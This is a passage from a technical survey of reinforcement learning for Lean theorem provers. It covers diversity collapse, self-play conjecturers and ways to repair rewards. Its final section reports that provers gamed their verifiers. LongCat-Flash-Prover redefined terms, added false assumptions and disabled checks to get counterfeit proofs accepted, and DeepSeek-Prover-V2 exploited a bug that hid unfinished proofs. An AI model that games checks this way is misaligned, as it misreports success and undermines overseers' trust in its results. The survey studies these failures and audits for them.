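Burton also checked whether any change to the prompt would have helped. With 16 attempts, the prover solved 38 problems when the instructions were paraphrased, the same as with no change, and only 25 when irrelevant comments such as "approach alpha" were added. It solved 48 when the prompt suggested a tactic in words without forcing it, so the content of the suggestion seems to matter. In the 64 ordinary samples, the prover opened every attempt with the same tactic on 49% of the problems, and the median problem got only two different openings.

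Other provers responded differently. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, also trained by reinforcement learning, solved 126 problems without skeletons and 127 with them, including three that no prover in the study had solved by ordinary sampling. A version of Goedel-Prover without reinforcement learning solved fewer problems with skeletons in all three runs, and its average fell from 97.7 to 87.7. The base version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved nothing with or without skeletons. Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created both the ability to prove theorems and its collapse onto a few strategies.

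The model's own paper makes this conclusion hard to accept. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's final version solves 50.0% of the same benchmark with 32 attempts and 50.7% with 64, while Burton reports 17.2% for both. Even with skeletons, the model solved 24.6% with 64 attempts in his tests, about half of what ordinary sampling achieved in the original ones. Also in his tests, Goedel-Prover solved only 36.9% with 32 attempts, while its developers reported 57.6%.

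Burton's settings differed in several ways. He sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1, which by itself reduces variety. He also allowed half as many tokens per proof and less than half the checking time, and used different prompts. The skeletons may have helped partly by making up for a poor setup. Of the 17 problems gained in the first run, other provers usually solved 15 without help.

The base version can also prove some theorems. It solved 29.7% with 128 attempts when Xin and colleagues put three example proofs in the prompt. Fine-tuning on millions of proofs had already brought the 32-attempt score to 48.2% before reinforcement learning produced the final version. Burton did not test the intermediate, fine-tuned version, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Goedel-Prover also plateaued, solving 36.9% with both 16 and 32 attempts.

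Burton acknowledges that the plateau at 42 comes from a single run and that skeletons may simply help weaker provers more. His count of opening tactics is still good evidence that the prover samples narrowly under his settings. It doesn't show how narrow the prover is in normal use or which stage of training made it narrow.

### New abilities or better odds

These experiments are part of a wider dispute over whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark,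 a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts per problem.

They also found that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that RLVR sharpens a model within the limits of its base model, whereas training on a stronger model's output can extend those limits.

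One objection is that base models may reach the right answer by luck, since the verifier for ordinary mathematics checks only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are even less of a concern in Lean, which checks the whole proof.

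Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the total can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. The model learned early in training to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, which puts its pass@256 within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise this figure and can still narrow the model. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

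Some of the apparent gains may not be new abilities. A base model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem it rarely solves can look impossible for it. Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence of new abilities from a second test, in which they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

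The two sides may be closer than they appear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making single steps more reliable can bring long solutions within reach. If a proof needs 60 steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, about one attempt in 650,000 succeeds. At 95% per step, about one in 22 does. The two cases differ only in their odds, but a prover with a realistic budget would not solve the problem until after training. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), similarly concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the edge of the base model's ability. The argument continues, with *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reporting that in arithmetic, RLVR changed a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of errors.

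Results for provers don't all point to sharpening. Xin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on miniF2F with far more attempts than most studies use:

| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% |

The gap was widest at the largest number of attempts, whereas it should have closed or reversed as attempts increased if training had only sharpened the model. He et al. started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same general method, but got the opposite result. Their run was shorter and used a lower learning rate, different theorems and a different test set. Narrowing therefore seems to depend on details of the training and the test, and either outcome is possible with a perfect verifier.

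### Remedies and their costs

He and colleagues tried an "unlikeliness reward", which ranks the attempts at a problem by probability and reduces the reward for the more probable correct proofs by up to a quarter. Wrong proofs still get nothing. During one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, the untrained model solved 7,707 and the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860. Training with the new reward and a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model increased the total to 8,023, though success with one or two attempts was slightly lower than under ordinary GRPO.

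Updating the model several times on each batch also helped the rarer proofs, because the common ones soon reached a cap on how far their probabilities could move. Each extra update added about 70 seconds to a step that took more than three minutes, and training became unstable with four updates. The stronger penalty alone stopped the losses at large k but improved little on the starting model.

A penalty can also be too weak to preserve a strategy that succeeds less often. Every complete, correct proof earns the same reward, but some strategies produce one more often than others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a limit for a penalty based on forward KL. If the leading strategy starts with half of the attempts, it will end up with at least 95% of them if its lead in average reward is at least ten times the penalty strength. At a penalty strength of 0.02, a lead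 of 20 percentage points in success rate is enough.

Kruszewski and colleagues instead used an adjustable mixture of forward and reverse KL as the objective. When the mixture was mostly reverse KL, it roughly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. With more forward KL, it gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they compared and still improved on the starting model's pass@1, though by less than GRPO did. They had to cap the rewards to keep this setting stable.

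Chen and colleagues studied which problems to train on and when to stop. The table shows pass@1 and pass@256 on two benchmarks. The standard recipe here already gives extra weight to failures, which helps preserve variety.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
| Standard, 20 passes | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 passes | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
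| Skipping problems solved at least 6 times in 8 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 |
| Weighted towards unsolved problems | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

Every remedy in the table lowers pass@1 somewhat. This is often a reasonable trade for a prover, because Lean can pick out one correct proof from hundreds of attempts. It is a worse trade when computing time is scarce or a user sees only one answer. Weighting towards unsolved problems also takes extra sampling, because the developers must attempt a problem before deciding whether to skip it.

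Preserving old solutions is also a more modest goal than finding new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that losses concentrate on problems the base model rarely solves, where a small sample can easily miss the correct approach. The paper's remedy protects those approaches but doesn't add any that the base model lacked. For problems with no successful attempts, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reward learning can't begin without some outside structure, and proposes a graded sequence of problems.

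## Provers that invent their own problems

In most of the training runs described so far, the problems came from people, and progress slowed as the fixed lists ran out of problems of the right difficulty. A conjecturer invents new problems, and could in principle do so for as long as training continues.

Letting a prover invent its own problems brings training closer to full recursion. A fixed list keeps the prover working on the subjects people chose, such as number theory and inequalities, even if its proofs become narrow. With a conjecturer, the statements from one round help train the model that writes the next round's statements, so the choice of subject can drift too, and the kernel does not prevent this.

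### True, provable and useless

A useful training problem should be at the right level of difficulty, and its proof should also help with other problems people care about. Lean's verdicts show how often the prover succeeds, but not whether a proof will help with anything else.

A trained prover learns nothing from an easy fact such as 17 + 26 = 43, but hard problems can be useless too. Suppose a statement joins eight equations with "or", and only one of them is true, with an easy proof. In Lean, a proof of "A or B" usually picks one side and proves it. A prover that picks equations at random will succeed in one attempt out of eight, so the statement looks hard. But the difficulty lies in guessing which equation is true, so the prover learns little mathematics from it.

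### Starting from the axioms

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) contrasts mathematics with games such as chess and Go, whose rules fix the starting position and determine who wins. The rules of mathematics don't determine which statements are worth proving, so the paper's system, Minimo, has to choose for itself. It starts with randomly set parameters and the axioms of one subject (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory), without any human proofs.

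An untrained model would write gibberish, so a program restricts it to tokens that can continue a well-formed conjecture. The same model then guides a search for a proof. When the search succeeds, the program measures difficulty by how improbable the proof was under the current model. It labels conjectures "hard" if their proofs are among the least probable 10%, and the model learns to write conjectures of a requested difficulty. Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds with 200 conjectures each.

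At first the search proved only 10 to 20% of the conjectures, so the system also used the failed searches. A failed search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 may derive 2 + 1 = 3, and the system then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the statement it had set out to prove. This produced hundreds of true statements per round. Without this step, the conjecturer reverted to proposing easy statements in all three subjects.

Over the rounds, Minimo also solved a growing share of problems that people had chosen: 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which introduces beginners to Lean. It proved four of Kleene's theorems only after the last round. All of these theorems have fairly short proofs from the axioms, which matters because Minimo can't reuse its own theorems as lemmas.

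That restriction also affected its conjectures, which became harder mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged under multiplication, early conjectures included e = e. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that for every g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Multiplying by e changes nothing, so both sides equal e. The nine-step proof is correct, but the theorem is too trivial to interest mathematicians.

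### Conjectures that are barely provable

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) began with far more human material. It trained the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to act as both prover and conjecturer. Its list of problems was LeanWorkbook, about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary language. The conjecturer receives a theorem the prover has already proved, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related statement. In each round, the prover makes 32 attempts at each unproved statement on the list and at each selected conjecture. The number of conjectures selected is at most the number of unproved statements.

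The conjecturer then trains on a selection of its own conjectures. Each must have a proof that uses the given lemma, and the prover must have succeeded in 1 to 8 of its 32 attempts. The program then divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement and discards the lowest 20%. A long statement with a very short proof is probably padded.

These rules judge conjectures one at a time, so they can't stop the conjectures from all becoming alike. In early experiments, the conjecturer wrote mostly about algebraic manipulation, even when its prompts included number theory. Dong and Ma responded by weighting the selected conjectures to resemble the unproved statements on the list. They represent every statement as a vector taken from the model, and each unproved statement gives its weight to the nearest conjecture, so a conjecture that isn't nearest to any of them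 gets no weight.

After 48 rounds, 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The previous best result, from a prover trained by expert iteration, was 13.2%. That prover started from a different model, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of conjecturing. But when Dong and Ma ran expert iteration from the same starting model as STP, it also fell well behind STP.

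A second run, with the proof checker Isabelle, helps explain why. At one stage, the prover made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 unproved statements, and only 131 attempts were correct. The prover could therefore learn from at most 0.2% of the statements, whereas at least 47% of the conjectures had a proof.

The invented theorems also helped with other problems. At the end of the Lean run, Dong and Ma retrained the base model with and without the proofs of conjectures. Including these proofs raised the score with 128 attempts from 58.3% to 61.2% on miniF2F and from 17.4% to 19.5% on ProofNet. This comparison probably understates the value of the conjectures, because the model retrained without them still learned from proofs of LeanWorkbook statements, and STP may have found some of those proofs only because of its conjectures.

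Some of the conjectures are odd. For example, the conjecturer started from a theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1 and produced the statement that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1, even though the remainder is always 0. Dong and Ma suggest that proving it may help the model connect algebra with number theory, but concede that such a statement is unlikely to appear in any collection of problems.

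### Adding a guide

STP's rules each target a particular kind of bad conjecture. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that over long training runs, conjecturers still drift towards artificially complex problems that don't help the prover improve. They therefore added a language model that scores the conjectures. Dong and Ma are among the co-authors. The method, called SGS, has three roles:

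- The solver writes proofs.
- The conjecturer reads an unsolved target problem and writes a simpler statement meant to help with it.
- The guide reads both statements and scores the invented one.

All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The solver and conjecturer then train separately, and the guide stays fixed.

The targets were the 3,323 problems left in the first Goedel-Prover's translated collection after the researchers removed easy problems and many that seemed unprovable. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every target, plus eight at one invented problem for each target still unsolved. It then trained on its correct proofs of problems it had solved in no more than half of its attempts. The main run lasted 200 rounds.

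The conjecturer's reward for an invented problem is

R = R_solve × R_guide.

R_solve is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, so harder problems score higher. But R_solve is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in that round. R_guide is the guide's score, scaled to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts at an invented problem that is not among the easiest. Then s is 0.25 and R_solve is 0.75. A guide score of 0.2 gives a reward of 0.15, while a score of 0.9 gives 0.675. If the low-scoring problem were harder and the solver succeeded only once in eight attempts, the conjecturer's reward would rise only to 0.175.

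The guide follows a written rubric that awards up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no redundant assumptions. A moderately complex conclusion earns no points for simplicity, and a very complex one, such as a string of unrelated alternatives joined by "or", reduces the whole score to zero. Because the points are added, a trivial and irrelevant theorem can still score 3 out of 8 if it has a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions. The solve-rate reward has to screen out trivial theorems.

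SGS solved more targets than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts, SGS had solved almost 10% after 8 million. It also overtook STP on the same targets after about a million attempts. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had an advantage in this comparison because it had made 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes.

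### What each part contributed

Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved so far and used it to estimate the ceiling that each version would eventually reach. They then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Conjecturer sees targets | Conjecturer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
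| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no guide, better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No target problems | No | Yes | No | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Without the guide, the conjecturer came to rely on the kind of statement described above. The share of invented problems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. For one target about the side lengths of a figure, the full system late in training produced a related problem that put the sides in a fixed order, a natural step in a proof by cases. The version without the guide produced a convoluted set of alternatives.

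These convoluted problems were solvable and outnumbered those from the full system, so the solver had more training data. It still solved fewer targets. Lean had accepted every proof in that data, so the worse result came from the choice of problems.

The loss was small, though. The two ceilings differ by 1.6 points, and when the researchers refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by about 1.1 points. If both ceilings are independently that uncertain, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the gap. The refits also come from a single run, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. The full system's lead at every point in training is stronger evidence that the guide helped. The version without a guide still did much better than reinforcement learning alone, so its worthless problems seem to have wasted effort without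 damaging the solver much.

Showing the conjecturer the target problems mattered more. A conjecturer that never saw them wrote many problems that were hard for the solver, but training on these problems did not help the solver with the targets. This version also lacked the guide, so the fair comparison is with the version that lacked only the guide, which gained substantially.

Freezing the conjecturer is a simple way to prevent it from degenerating, and AlphaProof used a fixed model to write problem variants. In the SGS experiment, the frozen conjecturer helped at first, but the solver soon learned to solve most of the problems the conjecturer could write. Fewer problems were then suitable for training, so the method became little more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

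### When the solver stops varying

The loss of proof variety described in the previous section does further damage when the loop includes a conjecturer, because the conjecturer's reward depends on posing problems that the solver solves only some of the time.

Suppose a solver passes 30% of its attempts at 100 invented problems. If it has a 30% chance on each problem, about 94 of them will have at least one success in eight attempts, and hardly any will have eight. The conjecturer can then learn from the differences between these problems. A solver that has lost its variety might write the same proof every time, passing all eight attempts on 30 problems and none on the other 70. The average is still 30%, but every reward is zero, because the solved problems get 1 − 1 = 0 and the unsolved ones get zero by rule.

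Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the solver with CISPO, a group-scoring method like GRPO. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and success rates clustered at zero and one. The conjecturer stopped learning, and the ceiling was essentially the same as without invented problems. With the solver's usual training method, entropy stayed stable. The researchers think the invented problems helped keep it stable by continually giving the solver something new to learn. They expect that CISPO could also work with a reward for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

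A conjecturer can also run short of suitable problems even when every problem it adds is valid. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) had a model invent short Python programs and predict their output. A strict check admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. With that check, accuracy rose from 14% to about 70% under every reward they tested, and without it accuracy fell below 1%. But the gains slowed after 160 training steps and stopped after about 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the invented programs qualified for the training pool. Loosening the check didn't help, because most of the shortage came from the requirement that problems match the solver's level. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

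### Judgement inside the loop

The guide is a language model, and no program verifies its scores. Lean still checks every proof, so a bad score can't put a false theorem into the training data, but it can waste months of computing on problems of no value.

Much of that judgement is human. Bailey and colleagues ran the system, read the invented problems, looked for flaws and changed the guide's instructions to penalize them, repeating this until the results looked good. The base model also followed the required answer format only 55% of the time, so they fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. Complicated "or" conclusions stayed rare largely because the rubric explicitly penalized them. Their rarity shows that the conjecturer responds to the guide, but is weak evidence that the guide can recognize useful problems in general.

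The average guide score stayed high throughout training, which could mean that the problems stayed good or that the conjecturer had learned what earns a high score. In Yi and colleagues' theory, a model converges to its verifier's "knowledge center", which suggests that a long enough run would settle on problems the guide scores highly, whether or not they are good. The number of targets solved is a better test, because Lean alone verifies the solutions once the targets are fixed. By that measure the guide helped a little.

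Some evidence also suggests that the invented problems served their purpose. As the solver came closer to proving a target, the problem invented for that target was more often suitable for training. Such problems may have helped the solver reach the target, but a solver that was improving generally would also start to solve the target and simpler related problems at around the same time.

Bailey and colleagues doubt that a fixed guide will be enough for the hardest problems, where the useful intermediate problems change as the solver improves. They propose training the guide to favour invented problems whose targets the solver proved soon afterwards. Lean's verdicts would then influence which problems the guide favours, although the solver would prove some of those targets for unrelated reasons.

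STP also depends on judgement, which its designers wrote into fixed rules about length and lemmas. Fixed rules are easier to inspect, but a conjecturer can satisfy them without doing what their designers wanted. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in R-Zero, a system that invents mathematics questions in ordinary language and has no proof checker. R-Zero penalizes questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. Over time the penalty fell even though repetition increased. The model recycled questions from earlier rounds and reused the same exercise with new details, such as turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels.

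R-Zero's scores typically levelled off or fell after three rounds. Li and colleagues instead compared questions by the method needed to solve them, including questions from all previous rounds, and scores kept rising for five rounds. They used a language model to turn each question into a short program for the comparison, so this remedy also relies on a model's unverified output.

### A theory of growing knowledge

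*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) examines when a prover and conjecturer could keep expanding the set of theorems they can prove. The paper models all theorems as points in a graph. An edge joins two theorems if any prover of the kind studied would have similar success rates on both. In each round, the conjecturer moves from known theorems to random neighbours, the prover tries to prove these neighbours, and the theorems it proves are used to train a new prover.

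Their main result assumes the following:

- Training starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
- A prover trained on a collection of proved theorems succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small share ε of them.
- Success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The conjecturer can list all the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite, and a large share of the edges touching any finite set of theorems lead out of it.

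If the prover succeeds on a theorem with probability p, it has at least a p/2 chance on each neighbour. A modest number of attempts will then find a proof, and the checker confirms it. Chen and Li prove that after t rounds the number of theorems the prover can prove is at least a constant times

((1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ.

Here a smaller κ means a better connected graph. In an infinite tree where every theorem has four neighbours, κ is 2. With ε at 5%, the guaranteed number grows by about 18% per round, or 27-fold in 20 rounds. With ε at 12.5% or more, the formula no longer guarantees growth. A simple chain of facts (1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on) doesn't qualify at any ε, because only two edges lead out of any unbroken stretch of it.

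The assumption about neighbours leaves out much of the practical difficulty because it gives the conjecturer a ready list of true theorems that are only slightly harder or easier than a known one. STP and SGS have to learn to write such statements, and many of their attempts are false or far too hard.

Chen and Li also point out that a prover's knowledge could grow exponentially and still be worthless if it consisted of ever more complicated arithmetic problems. They cite Minimo's inflated conjectures as a related failure. They therefore propose a second goal, which is to maximize the number of theorems within τ steps of something the prover can already prove. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems lie in different parts of the graph has more new theorems within reach.

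To pursue this goal, they measure the diversity of the training theorems. Start from a random training theorem, take τ random steps, and let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x. If π(x) is the share of time that an endless random walk would spend at x, the diversity is

1 / Σ (q(x)²/π(x)).

It equals 1 when the end points cover the graph as evenly as the endless walk does, and 0.1 when they cover only one of ten equal clusters.

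Their improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to make this number large, which favours neighbours that lead to different regions. Suppose each cluster contains 100 closely related theorems, and each theorem also has a neighbour in each of four other clusters. A conjecturer that picks neighbours at random leaves its cluster about 4% of the time, while the improved one leaves about 80% of the time. Chen and Li prove an advantage only for a special family of graphs like this one, though they expect it to hold more widely.

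Unlike the SGS guide, this measure doesn't depend on judging which theorems are elegant, but it also has no targets. If a cluster of convoluted "or" statements is as large and as well connected as a cluster of number theory, reaching it counts for just as much. Without targets, the SGS conjecturer still produced plenty of hard, provable problems, but they brought no gain. A diversity measure could make a conjecturer less repetitive, but people would still have to decide which theorems they want.

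## Proofs accepted through faults in the surrounding software

All the training runs described so far depend on an accepted file proving the statement given to the prover. This can fail in two ways. An unsound kernel can accept an object that does not prove its statement, which exposes everyone who uses that version of Lean. A faulty harness may give a sound kernel the wrong statement to check, or give the reward without a proper verdict from the kernel. Researchers found several kernel bugs in 2026, but the first two provers discussed below got false proofs accepted without exploiting one.

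### What a training loop trusts

A model's output passes through several pieces of software before the model receives a reward, and a fault in any of them can cause a false acceptance.

| Trusted part | Its job | What a fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Turns the text of a file into statements and proofs | Make Lean read something other than what the text appears to mean |
| Tactic front end | Builds the proof object and reports gaps | Report success when a gap remains |
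| Compiler | Runs a calculation as machine code when a proof asks for it | Turn a wrong result into an accepted fact |
| Permitted axioms | Supply what proofs may assume | Let a proof assume its own goal |
| Editable context | Holds the definitions, imports and notation around the theorem | Change what the theorem means |
| Result script | Converts Lean's output into a reward | Count a missing or unfinished proof as a success |

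Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean processes the file, a feature called metaprogramming. Mathematicians use it to write new tactics, but a model can also use it to change how Lean reads the rest of the file or to send definitions straight to the kernel. Checking a model's file therefore means running code that the model wrote. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how its author put 13 million lines of Lean generated by Anthropic into a sandbox before trying to compile them, because such code could in theory delete every file on the machine.

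### The LongCat-Flash-Prover run

The Chinese technology company Meituan released a prover with 560 billion parameters in March 2026. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), its developers report that the share of accepted attempts on the training problems rose sharply around the 80th step of reinforcement learning. They traced the jump to gaps in existing open-source software for evaluating proofs.

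That software checked that the file compiled without errors or unfinished proofs, and that the target theorem in it matched the one assigned. The model could edit everything else in the file, because long proofs need helper lemmas. But a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions that come before it. If the file redefines an operation that the theorem mentions, the theorem's wording stays the same but its meaning changes. The kernel then correctly accepts an easy proof of the altered theorem.

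Wang and colleagues found nine patterns of cheating. Besides redefining terms, the model's files could add a false assumption, keep Lean from processing the real theorem, or switch off some of Lean's safety checks.

To repair the reward, the team wrote a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured outline of its parts. The harness compares the submitted file's tree with the original problem's and rejects files that tamper with the problem or its context. The team then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. To measure the difference, they had two versions of the model write proofs for 1,024 training cases. One had continued to step 100 under the old reward, and the other had reached step 96 under the new one.

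| Files that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 | 715 |
| Compilation and theorem check | 999 | 702 |
| Both, plus syntax-tree check | 286 | 499 |

Under the old reward, 713 of the 999 accepted proofs, or 71%, were counterfeit. The check on the theorem had rejected only four files. Of the 702 files from the repaired model that passed the old checks, 203, or 29%, were still counterfeit. The model had trained for only 16 steps since the restart, and the version it restarted from may already have learned some of the tricks.

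These figures also support the earlier point that a verifier's error rate depends on the model it is checking. If the syntax-tree check is right about which proofs are genuine, the old checks passed 97% of the exploiting model's wrong outputs but only 39% of the repaired model's. At 97%, the theoretical threshold p* falls to about 51%, which is below the exploiting model's 72% error rate. Developers who had tested the same software on an earlier model that exploited the faults less could have found it almost flawless.

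Group scoring, described earlier for Leanabell-Prover, helps explain why such a trick can spread so quickly. If only one of 32 attempts passes, it scores about +5.6, over three times what each passing attempt scores when eight pass. On problems the model cannot prove without the trick, training rewards the trick most strongly while it is still rare. Once nearly every attempt passes, most groups contribute nothing to training, so little signal remains to teach the model real proofs.

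The exploiting model wrote 286 genuine proofs, compared with 499 from the repaired one. It may still have been able to prove many of the other theorems, because a proof that uses a trick doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem without it.

### A front-end bug and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

The gaps in LongCat's harness came from what its designers had left unchecked, whereas DeepSeek-Prover-V2 benefited from a bug in Lean itself, though outside the kernel. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the bug affected versions of Lean before 4.20.0 and involved a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma. When this tactic leaves a gap, Lean normally fills it with the "sorry" placeholder and prints a warning, but sometimes a second error suppressed the warning. The file then appeared to contain a finished proof, although none had gone through ordinary kernel checking. At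 least three of the model's claimed solutions depended on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench.

According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026), DeepSeek disclosed the problem in its own technical report, noting that the 7-billion-parameter version sometimes combined the faulty tactic with lemmas from one part of the library. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but only users who upgrade get the fix. Many harnesses stay on an old version because files written for one version of Lean and Mathlib may not compile on another. Bodla and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, the same version as LongCat's server, and found that the bug could still be exploited there.

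They tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems, using both ordinary sampling and a search method that splits problems into subgoals. Their harness accepted a proof if it compiled and contained no visible placeholder. They then had Lean list the axioms behind every accepted proof and removed the proofs that depended on the hidden placeholder.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
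|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Ordinary sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With ordinary sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts solved only one more problem, not the five it first seemed to. The audit also reversed a ranking. With search and 128 attempts, the DeepSeek model had solved 25 problems, not the 44 that had first put it ahead of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B's 36.

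This experiment involved no training, so the counterfeits came from tendencies the model already had. The model sometimes used the same pattern on miniF2F and on a set of physics problems, but none of those attempts produced an accepted counterfeit.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Bodla and Yang also audited Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which had been through reinforcement learning, and a model from a third family, Kimina-Prover. Neither had an accepted proof that relied on the placeholder, even though the Lean version they used had the bug. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model happens to try it. But the audit looked for only one kind of fake proof and would have missed one that redefined a term in the theorem.

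### Bugs in the kernel in 2026

Kernel bugs are rarer than harness faults, but AI has made them easier to find. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release notice dated 22 July, reports that Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. Programs in that position already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted.

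The kernel bug mentioned at the start was more serious. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a nearly century-old problem about whole numbers, on 25 July, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complex definitions. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour.

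The false disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Having two kernels helps most when their mistakes are unrelated and a proof runs into them by chance, and less when a proof is built to combine them. According to de Moura, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of the nanoda bug.

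A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because it ported the official code for these definitions. Its developers are trying to prove that it implements Lean's logic correctly, and de Moura expects that completing the proof would have exposed the bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports one earlier kernel bug that the project found this way.

After the July reports, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. Lean's developers fixed all of them, and nanoda would have caught every one.

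Like the Collatz bug, these mistakes could be reached only through metaprogramming, and some users proposed restricting it. De Moura rejects this as a way to protect the kernel, because an attacker can write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory. A training loop is easier to protect because the model submits only text. Developers can ban metaprogramming from submissions with little loss, since competition problems rarely call for new Lean syntax. Wang and colleagues include metaprogramming in their list of cheating patterns.

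A proof checker can accept a false proof even when its kernel has no bug. Lean lets a proof settle a calculation by compiling it and running the result, which is fast but requires trusting the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) describes a function for cutting up text whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition in one extreme case. The two answers contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed part of the fault within about three hours and the rest within five days.

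### Axiom reports, rechecking and comparator

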